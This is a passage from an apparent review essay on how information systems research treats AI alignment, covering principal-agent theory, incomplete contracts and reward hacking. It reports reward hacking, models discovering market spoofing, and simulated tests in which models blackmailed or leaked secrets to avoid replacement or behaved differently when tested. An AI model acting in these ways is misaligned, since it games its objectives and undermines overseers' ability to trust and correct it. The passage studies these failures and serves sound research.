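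The result is limited because it assumes an owner who knows what is good for them and acts on it. Russell told the TED audience that a self-driving car should not let a five-year-old passenger switch it off on the way to preschool, and that a machine should defer more to people the more rational they are. He also lists unsolved problems with the approach, including how to weigh different people's preferences and what to do when preferences change.

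Russell points out that assistance games resemble the principal–agent problem, a likeness IS scholars will recognise. The difference, he writes, is that a robot, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own. The robot needs information about what the person wants, but no incentive to provide what they want.

### Better people, or simpler ones

Russell was advising people who build machines. Han and Nikou replaced learning with human improvement, which made everyone whom a machine might observe responsible for becoming better. They write that because AI may learn from us, "we need to behave well".

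Russell had answered that worry in his talk by saying that a machine can work out people's motives without copying their conduct. He gave the example of a passport official who takes bribes to feed a family and send the children to school. A robot that understood this would help get the children to school, not start stealing. Han and Nikou's advice makes more sense for systems that imitate people, as language models partly do when they learn to predict human writing. But Han and Nikou present it as part of a proposal that does not rely on imitation.

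The suggestion that people might become "simpler" is harder to defend. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes social media algorithms that maximise clicks and learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably. Russell wants to prevent AI systems from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. If making people simpler counts as progress towards alignment, so does this manipulation. Han and Nikou surely did not intend this, but their version of the principles does not rule it out.

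They also differ from Russell on what "values" are. They propose that IS researchers identify human values according to various schools of philosophy, decide which are critical in the design and use of AI, and rank those for different groups of users. They say programmers should give priority to essential goods such as safety, healthcare, food and shelter. In *Aligning artificial intelligence with human values* (2022), written with the same two co-authors, they went further and concluded that it is possible to define a finite set of human values and adapt it to the stable tasks that AI systems will perform.

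Russell thinks this approach is dangerous. In a passage from *Human Compatible*, reproduced in Gardels's Noema essay *Human-Compatible AI*, he calls "putting in values" "exactly the mistake I am saying we should avoid". He argues that values are very hard to get exactly right and that an error could be catastrophic. He uses "value" to mean only how desirable something is, even something as ordinary as pizza, and recommends the word "preferences" to avoid confusion with morality.

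Han and Nikou take a reasonable argument from the philosopher Iason Gabriel that preferences may not be enough to instruct a machine, because what people prefer now may differ from what they would prefer in the longer run. Russell's definition meets part of this objection, because it concerns the whole life that a person would prefer. A list of values can help a design team decide what to build. But if the team gives the list to an optimiser as its goal, the list is one more fixed objective, and nothing in that objective makes the machine protect anything the team forgot to include.

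Han and Nikou call their own proposals tentative and possibly naïve. A reader who learned the three principles from them would get a sensible research programme on human values, but not the part of Russell's proposal that addresses misspecification.

### A tutorial for managers

Robert Boncella of Washburn University presents his tutorial as a road map of research topics. He defines the alignment problem as making AI systems act in line with "human values, ethics, and intentions". He divides it into the definition of objectives, conflicts with complex human values, robustness and safety, long-term consequences, and the interpretation of people's preferences. These parts overlap with all three concepts that Jha and colleagues distinguish.

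Most of the tutorial consists of four tables. They describe nine AI methods, five types of AI that the alignment problem affects most, eight types of managerial decision, and the alignment issues that arise when managers use AI methods for those decisions.

The table of affected AI types comes closest to the original ideas because it shows that a system can do well on its measure without doing what its makers want. According to the row on reinforcement learning, agents can discover "shortcuts" to high rewards that do not serve the intended goals. This is reward hacking, although the row does not use the term. The table also describes how evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions by repeated mutation and selection, may exploit loopholes in the measure of fitness. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces data and another judges it, may maximise their objective without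 meeting human expectations.

But none of these three types appears in the table about managers' decisions. Deep learning is the only type in both tables, and the complaint there is different. Doctors may not trust a model that classifies medical images because they cannot see how it reached its answer. Boncella explains the mechanism only for kinds of AI that he does not connect to any decision.

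### Twenty examples and their faults

Boncella lists ten examples of misalignment in business and gives ten more in the table about decisions. The examples differ a good deal in what goes wrong.

| Fault | In the list of business examples | In the table of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Misspecification** | Automated trading that is profitable now and harmful later; supply chain software that overemphasises cost-cutting | – |
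| **Bias in data** | Recruitment; credit scoring; predictive policing; loan approval | A tool that keeps suggesting men for technical jobs |
| **Plain error** | Chatbots that misread customers' emotions; wrong diagnoses from incomplete data | Legitimate payments classed as fraud; large purchases flagged as anomalies; a stock forecast that misses recent trends; a sector forecast that ignores disruptions; a misread query about "below-average" sales; phrases misread across cultures |
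| **Poor presentation** | – | A sales chart whose axis does not start at zero; a list of weak markets without context |
| **None of these** | Marketing that manipulates people or invades their privacy; monitoring of employees | A medical model that doctors cannot interpret |

Only two of the twenty are clear cases of misspecification, and the supply chain is the better one. If a firm tells a system to minimise costs, and those costs leave out working conditions and pollution, a more capable system will find suppliers that treat workers worse and pollute more.

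The five cases of bias could arguably count as misspecification too. A recruitment program trained on past hiring learns to predict whom the firm used to hire, which is a proxy for who would do the job well. On that reading, the objective is at fault as well as the data. More records of the same kind would not help, and the designers would have to choose another target, such as later performance at work. Even if all five cases counted, the total for misspecification would be seven out of twenty. Boncella does not distinguish between a faulty objective and faulty data, and attributes the recruitment bias simply to past data.

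Plain errors are the largest group. A fraud detector that stops a genuine payment has the right objective but misclassifies the payment, rather than exploiting a loophole. The two forecasts are examples of distributional shift, one of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", because the models learned from past trends and were then used in a disrupted market. The firm can respond with newer data or a warning that conditions have changed, without changing the objective.

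Boncella cites "Concrete Problems" for the claim that poorly aligned data mining tools "might miss patterns or produce misleading insights". His example is a bank that mistakes legitimate payments for fraud. Missing a pattern is not one of the paper's five problems, and the paper's own examples include an office-cleaning robot that covers up a mess. Boncella also cites "Amodei & Clark 2016" for a claim about misunderstood queries, but that work is missing from his list of references.

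The sales chart is the example furthest from the original meaning of reward hacking. Suppose sales rise from 100 to 104 and the vertical axis of a bar chart starts at 98. The first bar is then 2 units high and the second is 6, so growth of 4 per cent looks like a tripling. The chart misleads people, but no system has learned anything or pursued any goal, and redrawing the axis corrects it. It would be reward hacking if a program had learned to cut off the axis because managers rated charts with steeper growth more highly, but Boncella does not describe such a program.

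Software that monitors employees may do exactly what the employer wants at the expense of the staff. The dispute is then over whose interests count. Boncella's conclusion does not address this conflict when it calls for decisions that are "ethical, fair, and aligned with organizational goals". A system can meet the last condition and fail the other two. That last condition also returns to the standard of business–IT alignment.

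Boncella's tutorial appeared twice in the same volume of the journal, on pages 488–498 of issue 2 and pages 194–204 of issue 4. The two versions have the same title, abstract, tables, examples, conclusion and references, and differ only in issue, page numbers and digital identifier. A count of IS papers on AI alignment should include the tutorial only once.

### A definition in three sentences

Storey, Yue and colleagues (2025) explain AI alignment in only three sentences in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the discipline. They say that a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people and organisations around it, should behave consistently with human values. Alignment involves "precisely prioritizing fundamental human values" within the language model. This is often done through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's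 judgements of the model's answers guide its training.

| | Han and Nikou | Boncella | Storey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is aligned** | AI systems, with some adjustment by people | Almost any AI method in business, charts included | A sociotechnical system, by way of its language model |
| **To what** | Human values | Human values, ethics, intentions and organisational goals | Fundamental human values |
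| **How failure arises** | The AI does not know people's values, or learns bad ones | Shortcuts, biased data, errors, opacity | Behaviour that nobody can derive from the system's parts |
| **Remedy** | Study and rank values; behave better | Careful design and oversight | Human feedback in training |

Of the three, only Storey and colleagues name a method that developers of language models use for alignment, which makes their definition the most practical. However, the method changes only the model, while they want the whole sociotechnical system to follow human values. They also don't explain how they get from preferences to values. Their glossary describes human feedback as a way to align an agent with "human preferences", but a preference for one answer over another differs from a fundamental value.

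The glossary also explains that a model in training receives a score for its responses. That score is a proxy, so a model can learn to raise it with answers that please the people who judge them but are less accurate or useful. This remedy for misalignment is therefore open to reward hacking, a risk that Storey and colleagues do not mention.

They give a different reason why such systems are hard to control, strong emergence. The behaviour of the whole does not follow from the properties of its parts, so it can surprise the people who built it. Russell, in *If We Succeed* (2022), instead saw the danger in the fixed objectives that people give a highly competent machine. A recommender that maximises clicks may behave predictably and still harm its users. A company that worried only about emergence would watch for surprises and might never question the measure it had chosen to maximise.

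Later in the same article, Storey and colleagues recommend research on "IT-strategy alignment". They don't explain that "alignment" has its older meaning here, but IS readers probably don't need the explanation.

### Does a tutorial need breadth?

Boncella could defend his wide definition on practical grounds. A manager considering a recruitment tool has to weigh bias, errors, opacity and privacy together, and a tutorial on misspecification alone would leave out most of what can go wrong with the purchase. He promised a road map rather than a theory, and AI researchers had already widened the term. "Concrete Problems" also grouped five quite different faults under one heading.

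It sorted those faults by where they arise, however, which is the part a manager can use. An analyst can fix the sales chart in a minute, while an outdated forecast needs new data. Neither remedy would help with the supply chain system, and making that system more accurate in response to complaints would only make it better at cutting costs. Boncella leaves guidelines for avoiding or reducing alignment problems to future research. Adding a column to his last table with the fix for each problem would have kept every example and shown managers which ones require a different objective.

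## Alignment as a contract between a company and its language model

Principal–agent theory, which business schools already teach, describes what goes wrong when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. Shapiro and Shachter applied it to software in 2002. Later researchers treated a company and its language model as the two parties to a contract. Their work gives IS readers an account of how alignment fails, which the tutorials left out. Some think it fails because nobody can write down everything a company wants, while others think it fails because the company knows too little about the model it is adopting.

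### What a principal cannot see

Hidden characteristics are facts about an agent that the principal cannot learn before they make a deal. The economist George Akerlof's example was the market for used cars. The seller knows whether a car is sound and the buyer does not, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then withdraw, which lowers the average further. Economists call this adverse selection. A buyer can respond by screening, which means trying to find out, for instance by paying a mechanic to inspect the car. A seller can respond by signalling, which means offering evidence. A warranty is a good signal because it costs the seller of a bad car much more than the seller of a good one.

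Hidden actions are actions the agent takes after the deal that the principal cannot check. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, give the example of a project manager who works largely unsupervised and would rather deliver poor software than miss a deadline. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The employer can monitor the manager or offer an incentive, such as a bonus tied to user satisfaction.

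Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, work through an incentive with numbers. An employer sends a miner to look for gold and cannot see how hard the miner works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the probability of a good find from 1/3 to 2/3. On a fixed wage the miner has no reason to make the effort, and the employer, knowing this, pays the minimum, which in this example is zero. The employer's expected profit is

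1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = 1,000

If the employer instead pays $100 for a good find and nothing for a poor one, hard work becomes worthwhile for the miner, and the expected profit rises to

2/3 × (2,000 − 100) + 1/3 × 500 ≈ 1,433

The employer still cannot see the work. The bonus succeeds because the miner wanted money before the two of them met.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

No contract covers everything that might happen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, list some of the reasons: people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and working out and drafting every clause costs too much. AI designers face similar obstacles because they also make mistakes, some things people value are hard to measure, and engineering is expensive.

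Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, based their account of alignment on the likeness between reward functions and contracts. A reward function sets out which results count as good, much as a contract sets out what earns payment, and both leave gaps. When a contract between people does not cover a situation, law and culture supply the missing terms. A cleaner whose contract does not mention vases still walks round them, because everyone takes ordinary care for granted. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which knocks over a vase to finish sooner, has only its reward function to guide it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed studying how people use law and culture to fill the gaps in contracts, so that engineers could build AI that does the same.

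Their argument changes the remedy for misspecification. If every reward is bound to have gaps, treating a loophole as a drafting error and writing a better reward helps but is never enough. The system also needs some way to work out what its instructions leave unsaid.

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, apply the argument to language models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025). They define a contract as a pair (a, r), where a is the model's action and r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to prompt x. A complete contract would specify the right reward for every possible combination of prompt and answer. Developers can collect people's judgements on only a sample of these combinations, so the reward may be wrong for the rest. For instance, a model trained to be helpful may learn to write long answers because they score higher, whether or not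 they help.

This definition uses the word "contract" very loosely. Stanczak and colleagues write that a model implicitly accepts the contract, or rejects it by failing to converge on the desired output. An engineer would call the second case a failed training run, since nobody gave the model an offer it could refuse. Stanczak and colleagues consider the metaphor more useful for diagnosing problems than for solving them. Taken literally, it suggests two clearly defined parties and draws attention away from who sets the terms.

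The claim that AI lacks shared norms also needs some revision for language models, which pick up many norms from their training text. According to Stanczak and colleagues, these norms are predominantly Western. A model might fill gaps in its instructions with customs from outside the user's society, for example by suggesting an evening in a bar to someone who lives where alcohol is forbidden.

### How much an omission can cost

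Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved how bad an incomplete objective can be. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. Each attribute has a minimum level. The robot maximizes the proxy, and nobody changes the proxy along the way.

The theorem states that the robot will eventually push the person's total value below any level one cares to name, provided that two conditions hold:

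- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- At least one of the omitted attributes has a low enough floor.

An invented example with two attributes shows what the conditions do. Suppose a company values the number of enquiries its chatbot closes (c) and the goodwill of its customers (g). Brushing customers off closes more enquiries but uses up goodwill, so c + g cannot exceed 100. Each further enquiry is worth a little less than the one before, and the total value to the company is

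V = 20√c + g

The company rewards the chatbot for c alone.

| Enquiries closed | Goodwill | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 175 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 400 | −300 | 100 |
| 900 | −800 | −200 |

The proxy serves the company well for the first 100 enquiries. After that, each enquiry reduces goodwill by more than it is worth, but the chatbot's score keeps rising. If goodwill could not fall below zero, the chatbot would stop at 100 enquiries and leave the company 25 points better off than at the start. With a floor of −800, the company ends at −200, and lowering the floor further would make the result worse without limit.

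The first condition matters too. If every enquiry were worth a constant 2 points, the total would be 2c + g, or 100 + c when the budget is fully used, and it would keep rising however angry the customers became. The theorem therefore applies to an incomplete proxy only where returns diminish and what the proxy leaves out can get very bad, which is common enough in business.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They tried every pair of these as the proxy, and each time the total eventually fell below its starting value.

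A proxy can also fail by including something it should have left out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a system that should reach a goal worth M, but whose proxy also gives a reward of M/20 for each round spent at an intermediate step. Suppose M is 1,000 and the system needs about 100 rounds to reach the goal again after each success. Pursuing the goal then earns about 10 points a round, while staying at the intermediate step earns 50, so the best strategy under the proxy is never to reach the goal. In the same way, a sales program given a small reward for arranging meetings could keep arranging them without ever making a sale.

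Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two remedies for omissions. One is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes as they are, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is hard when the attributes are many and unknown. The other is to revise the proxy regularly. After the chatbot has closed 25 enquiries, closing one more gains 2 points and loses 1 point of goodwill, so the company should keep rewarding closures. At 100, the gain and the loss are equal, and the company should stop rewarding them. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change things faster than people can react, or obstruct the revision. The company must also be able to see how much goodwill is left.

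### LLM ATLAS, phase by phase

Kaltenpoth and Müller, of Paderborn University's business faculty, built their framework around what a company can see. They presented LLM ATLAS (Large Language Model Agency Theory-Led Alignment Strategy) in September 2024 at Wirtschaftsinformatik, a conference of the German-speaking IS community. In the framework, the company, represented by a data scientist, is the principal, and the language model is the agent. For each phase of adopting a model, they asked what the company cannot know. They then searched existing reviews of alignment research for methods that resemble economists' remedies for that lack of information.

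1. **Defining the business problem.** The data scientist gathers requirements from different parts of the company and decides which task the model should perform. Kaltenpoth and Müller call this phase essential for every later decision about alignment, but find no agency problem in it that directly concerns alignment.
2. **Acquiring and preparing data.** Public datasets are usually too large for anyone to judge their quality, so they have hidden characteristics. Data cards, which document what a dataset contains, serve as signals. So do datasets of good answers that people have written or checked. The company can also screen the data itself for bias and false information, though this takes time and money.
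3. **Selecting a model.** The company cannot see what a model learned before it came on the market. Published benchmark results and model cards, which describe how developers trained a model, are signals. For screening, the company can run benchmarks on models that nobody has yet assessed, or attack a model with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.
4. **Developing the model.** The data scientist adapts the model to the company's task but cannot observe what changes inside it, which Kaltenpoth and Müller treat as hidden action. Their remedy is incentives, and they compare human feedback in training to a project manager's bonus. They also count careful prompting, further training on good examples, supplying relevant documents with each question, and methods of explaining the model's output. Afterwards the company can screen the model again.
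5. **Deploying and monitoring.** The model may behave in unexpected ways once customers or employees use it. A second model can check its answers for falsehoods or offensive language, and rules can restrict which words it produces.

This checklist is useful because a company can learn from it when model cards and adversarial testing are worth using. Kaltenpoth and Müller are right that earlier reviews left this unclear. They describe the framework as a first proof of concept. They each sorted the literature independently and then discussed their differences, but they did not test the framework in a company.

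### From an incomplete objective to missing information

The framework attributes misalignment to a different cause than the theory it builds on. For Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the problem is that the reward captures too little of what people want, and a company would still have this problem if it understood every calculation inside its model. Kaltenpoth and Müller cite them for the claim that alignment problems typically originate from "information asymmetries" between an AI and its designers and users. Elsewhere, they correctly summarise Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield as treating misspecified rewards as fundamental. Their abstract combines the two causes by describing misspecifications that occur during adoption and that the company fails to notice because the model is a black box.

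Suppose the company with the chatbot decides in the first phase to maximise closed enquiries. It buys a model with an accurate model card and excellent benchmark results, and monitoring confirms that the chatbot does exactly what the company asked. Under the framework, there would be no agency problem in the phase where things went wrong, and goodwill could fall to −800 while the model passed every check. The company lacks information about its customers rather than about the model.

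The emphasis on hallucination follows from the same change. Kaltenpoth and Müller call hallucinations, meaning answers that are false or unfaithful to their source, "a main alignment concern" for language models. They define an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless, and honesty includes giving correct information, so under their definition a factual error is misalignment. They mainly attribute hallucinations to situations that are rare in the training data, where the model lacks knowledge and supplying the right documents may be enough. A faulty proxy can also cause hallucinations, because a model trained to produce likely text will not always produce true text.

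Hallucination also fits poorly under hidden actions. Kaltenpoth and Müller mention lawyers who faced sanctions for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could read the whole answer but failed to check whether the cases existed.

### Objectives, information and principals

The philosopher Travis LaCroix keeps the two causes apart and adds another. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, he describes three axes along which a system can be misaligned:

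- **Objectives.** The proxy differs from the real goal. Software for predicting crime learns from records of arrests, which partly measure where the police have been patrolling. It sends more officers to the same districts, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction.
- **Information.** People cannot observe, verify or predict what the system does. Besides hidden characteristics and hidden actions, LaCroix includes non-verifiability, where someone can see a result but cannot establish whether it meets the objective. The lawyers' invented cases come close to this.
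- **Principals.** The people with a stake in the system want different things. Developers, owners and users may be satisfied with a system that harms people who had no say in it.

Progress on one axis can cause trouble on another. A company that consults more of the people its system affects will find it harder to write an objective that suits them all. LLM ATLAS deals almost entirely with the information axis. The chatbot fails on the objectives axis, and also on the principals axis if its owner profits from treating customers badly.

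LaCroix's placement of safe exploration is also odd. He puts it on the information axis as a case of hidden action, because people cannot fully observe how a system learns. But in "Concrete Problems", the learning system lacked information. A robot that has not learned the danger of putting a wet mop in a socket is just as dangerous when its owner can see everything it does.

LaCroix also doubts the benchmarks on which LLM ATLAS relies. Measuring how far a proxy departs from the true objective requires formalising the true objective, and anyone who could do that would use the formalised objective as the proxy. He concludes that for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle. This is a convincing objection to a single score for alignment, but people can often recognise a bad result without a formula for a good one. The company could learn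 from complaints that its customers were furious. Similarly, a benchmark can show that a model gives instructions for making a bomb, even if no benchmark can certify that the model is aligned.

Since no measurement can settle whether a system is aligned, LaCroix treats alignment as a governance problem in which institutions keep deciding whether the system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. Regulators and liability rules can limit which objectives companies pursue. Audits and incident reports spread information, and public consultation gives affected people a say. A company therefore has to keep working on alignment after it chooses a model.

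### An agent with nothing to gain

LaCroix points out that an employee has values and interests before signing the contract, while the "values" of an AI system are the objective that people programmed into it. In economics, conflicting interests are therefore part of the relationship from the start. With AI, a conflict appears because nobody can specify the objective completely and correctly.

Emory University's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, an essay featuring the finance professor Wei Jiang, explains the consequences for corporate governance. In its opening example, researchers asked an AI system to design a railway network with the lowest risk of collisions, and it proposed halting all the trains. The law's usual remedies for bad agents, such as fiduciary duties and performance pay, presume motives that someone can influence or punish, but neither greed nor laziness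 led to this proposal. The essay's financial example is spoofing, in which a trader places orders and quickly cancels them to move the price. In simulations, learning systems discovered this tactic without being instructed to deceive anyone, but spoofing is a crime only if the trader intended it.

Screening carries over best from employees to language models because testing a model before use requires no assumption about its motives. Monitoring carries over only in part: it can catch a bad answer before a customer sees it, but it cannot make a system without interests behave better out of fear of the consequences, as it does with people.

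Signalling also applies to language models, but the signals come from the vendor rather than the model. The vendor writes the model card and decides which benchmark results to publish. It has ordinary commercial interests and knows far more about the model than the buyer does, so agency theory fits their relationship well. The theory also suggests that buyers should trust an unchecked model card less than a car warranty. A warranty is credible because it is expensive for the seller of a bad car, whereas a vendor loses little by publishing a flattering model card unless someone checks it.

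The word "incentive" keeps little of its original meaning when applied to a language model. The miner's bonus works because the miner already wants money, and if the employer stops paying it, the miner has no reason to go on working hard. A reward in training changes the model's parameters, so the changed behaviour continues after training without further rewards. Several of the methods that Kaltenpoth and Müller list under incentives, such as supplying documents with a question, involve no reward at all.

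The comparison with a bonus also hides a risk. Stanczak and colleagues identify the reward in human feedback as the incomplete contract. LLM ATLAS offers this reward as a remedy, even though its gaps cause reward hacking. Management scholars have long known that employees game their bonuses too, but Kaltenpoth and Müller leave this out of their analogy.

Real incentives can still influence the people behind the system. Emory University suggests holding a firm or developer liable for foreseeable harm whether or not anyone intended it, as product liability law does for dangerous goods. A firm that must pay for the damage has a reason to look for gaps in the objective before its system exploits them. The proposal would also require developers to document their reward functions and firms to test their systems under unusual conditions, as banks stress-test their balance sheets.

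### If models acquire goals of their own

Rauba and colleagues dispute the premise that an AI system has no aims beyond those its makers gave it. They cite simulated tests by Anthropic in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. On this view, a model that secretly works against its principal is a case of moral hazard. A model that behaves well until people trust and deploy it, then pursues other aims, is a case of adverse selection. Screening becomes less reliable because such a model may try to work out whether it is being tested and behave accordingly.

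If these tests are a guide to ordinary use, employees and models differ less than LaCroix and Emory University assume. They still differ, because the goals that Rauba and colleagues describe come from training or from the model's situation, so developers can try to change them, whereas an employer cannot retrain a worker not to want money. Rauba and colleagues accept that the idea of a contract is ill-defined for language models, and suggest that deployment might count as the moment of agreement. They propose borrowing mechanisms from economics, including reputation systems and tournaments, but do not explain how these would work or what a company could offer a model in place of the miner's $100.

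Whatever goals an AI system has, economic models of agency are also limited by their assumptions. Most assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take and is unsure only which one it will choose. They usually also assume that the principal is at least as capable as the agent, and that someone can enforce the contract. The mine owner knows that the miner can work or shirk, but the researchers who asked for a railway without collisions had apparently not considered that the trains could stand still. A larger bonus makes the miner dig harder, whereas a larger reward for avoiding collisions would not have made the trains move. An economist can build this kind of oversight into a model, but the bad outcome then follows almost directly from the assumption, and the economist learns little from the model about how to prevent it.

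## Reward hacking and the management literature on gamed measures

Kaltenpoth and Müller's analogy leaves out the problem of employees gaming their bonuses, which management researchers have written about since at least 1975. AI researchers first formally defined reward hacking in 2022, and their definition helps show how much of the idea the older work already contained.

### When a proxy is hackable

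In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a change of policy could raise the proxy and lower the true objective. Let J₁(π) be the total proxy reward that policy π can expect to earn, and J₂(π) the total true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

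J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Suppose a call centre wants to solve customers' problems but counts closed calls, which are easier to count.

| Policy | Calls closed per hour (proxy) | Problems solved per hour (objective) |
|---|---|---|
| **A:** work through the problem with the customer | 10 | 8 |
| **B:** end the call as soon as possible | 15 | 3 |

Switching from A to B raises the proxy by 5 and lowers the objective by 5, so closed calls are a hackable proxy. A manager who saw only the first column would report a 50 per cent improvement.

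The manager might respond by banning policy B. Suppose that leaves A and two others: C, which closes 8 calls and solves 4 problems, and D, which closes 12 and solves 9. Now whoever closes more calls also solves more problems, and the proxy looks safe. But a worker could follow C on a random 40 per cent of days and D on the rest. On average that worker would achieve

0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 12 = 10.4 calls closed

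0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 7 problems solved

Compared with A, the mixture closes more calls and solves fewer problems, so the proxy is hackable after all.

The paper's main result depends on random mixtures of this kind. If the agent may choose from all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it rates all policies the same. The same is true if the agent may choose only from policies that come close to the best possible score, or only from those that act almost without randomness. The result fails for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set whose policies do not all behave alike, there is a useful proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable.

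They illustrate the finite case with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally important to its owner. If the owner rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no change that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward. If the owner rewards it for the attic alone, it earns more proxy reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, so the proxy is hackable. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out if all of them together matter no more than any single thing it includes, a condition few performance reviews would meet.

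The definition is strict, as its authors admit. It depends on whether a bad change of policy exists, not on whether a learning program would find it. It also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the objective, which are mostly harmless because training is unlikely to reach them. A robot learning to wash dishes, for example, won't learn to solve climate change. Pan and colleagues had built faulty proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. The practical advice in the 2022 paper is to limit the policies an agent can choose from or how hard it optimises, and to check what it has learned before using it.

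### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (*Academy of Management Journal*, 1975) is the closest precursor to reward hacking in management research. Kerr collected cases in which organisations wanted one behaviour but rewarded another. Universities hoped for good teaching but promoted people for their research. An insurance company wanted its staff to settle surgical claims accurately, and judged accuracy partly by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained when they received too little, but seldom when they received too much. The company also expected staff to pay most claims within a couple of days, which discouraged them from writing to a doctor for details, and new employees soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt.

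The insurer's complaint count fits the 2022 definition of a proxy. Overpaying reduces complaints but also reduces accuracy. Like AI researchers, Kerr located the fault in the reward system, since the staff were responding sensibly to it. He thought changing the rewards was more promising than hiring better people or training them to care more. He blamed managers' fondness for objective criteria and easily seen behaviour, which would also explain the call centre.

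Kerr's cases, however, involve much less search than reinforcement learning, which can find a strategy that nobody had thought of. Anyone who knew how the insurer judged its staff could have predicted the overpayments. Some of his cases may not be misspecification. He listed hypocrisy among the causes, because some managers privately want what they reward and only claim to want something else. A better measure would not help these managers, since the one they have already serves their purpose.

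### Goodhart's law

In the same year, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government puts pressure on it for control purposes. The familiar version about measures and targets came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Skalse and colleagues credit Goodhart with the underlying observation, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as "fundamentally rooted in Goodhart's Law".

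The law covers more ground than reward hacking does. Manheim and Garrabrant, whom Skalse and colleagues cite, separated four ways in which a measure can fail under pressure, and the call centre could suffer from all of them:

- **Noise.** The worker who closed the most calls last month was partly lucky, and will probably do less well next month.
- **Extremes.** Closing and solving went together between 8 and 12 calls an hour, but the pattern breaks down at 15.
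- **Causes.** Experienced staff closed more calls and solved more problems. Pressing a beginner to close calls does not supply the experience.
- **Adversaries.** Workers who want the bonus hang up on purpose.

In the first case, the measure is only less informative than it seemed. The lucky worker is probably still above average, and nobody has solved fewer problems as a result. In the other three, the true objective can fall while the proxy rises, as reward hacking requires, and only the last depends on intent. Goodhart's law is therefore useful as a warning, but a manager who knows only that the target has spoiled the measure can't tell whether to wait for more data, cap the target, train the staff or audit the calls.

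### Why a bonus should sometimes be weak

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's multitask model of 1991 goes furthest towards a remedy. They asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when some are harder to measure than others. In one of their examples, paying teachers by test scores may lead them to neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

Their result on weak incentives assumes that closing calls and solving problems compete for the same working hours, and that the company can measure only the first. On a fixed wage, the worker will still put in some effort, because some work is pleasant or at least better than boredom. Neither task pays more than the other, so the worker has no reason to resist dividing the time as the company asks. If the company adds a bonus for each closed call, every minute spent on a difficult problem costs the worker money, so the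 worker shifts time from solving problems to closing calls. The company can't restore the balance with a second bonus for solved problems, because it can't count them. It can only make the first bonus smaller. If solved problems matter enough, the best bonus is very small or zero, even though the company measures closed calls perfectly.

The right bonus for one task depends on how well the employer can measure another. Holmström and Milgrom also argued that a company can put easily measured tasks in one job with a strong bonus, and the rest in another with a fixed wage. The call centre could pay some staff per call for password resets and pay others a salary for handling billing disputes.

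The model describes an incomplete proxy and closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes. But the weak bonus depends on a worker who will do some unpaid work on the other task, and a program that learns from the proxy alone has no such inclination. A smaller reward does not weaken the program's incentive either. An employee weighs a bonus against the effort and may work less hard if the company halves it, but halving every reward in a program's training does not change the ranking of policies, so the same policy is still the best. The AI counterpart of a weak bonus is to optimise less. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward at first rises with the proxy, then collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A developer who stops before the collapse keeps most of the gain, much as an employer does by keeping the bonus small.

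Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI directly. They assume that a program's work has several qualities, that its evaluation measures only some, and that the program has limited resources to divide among them. Let w be the weight that people give to a quality, r the weight that the evaluation gives it, and λ a number between 0 and 1 for how far the evaluation drives the program's behaviour. The program then acts as if the weights were

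λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality, and (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one

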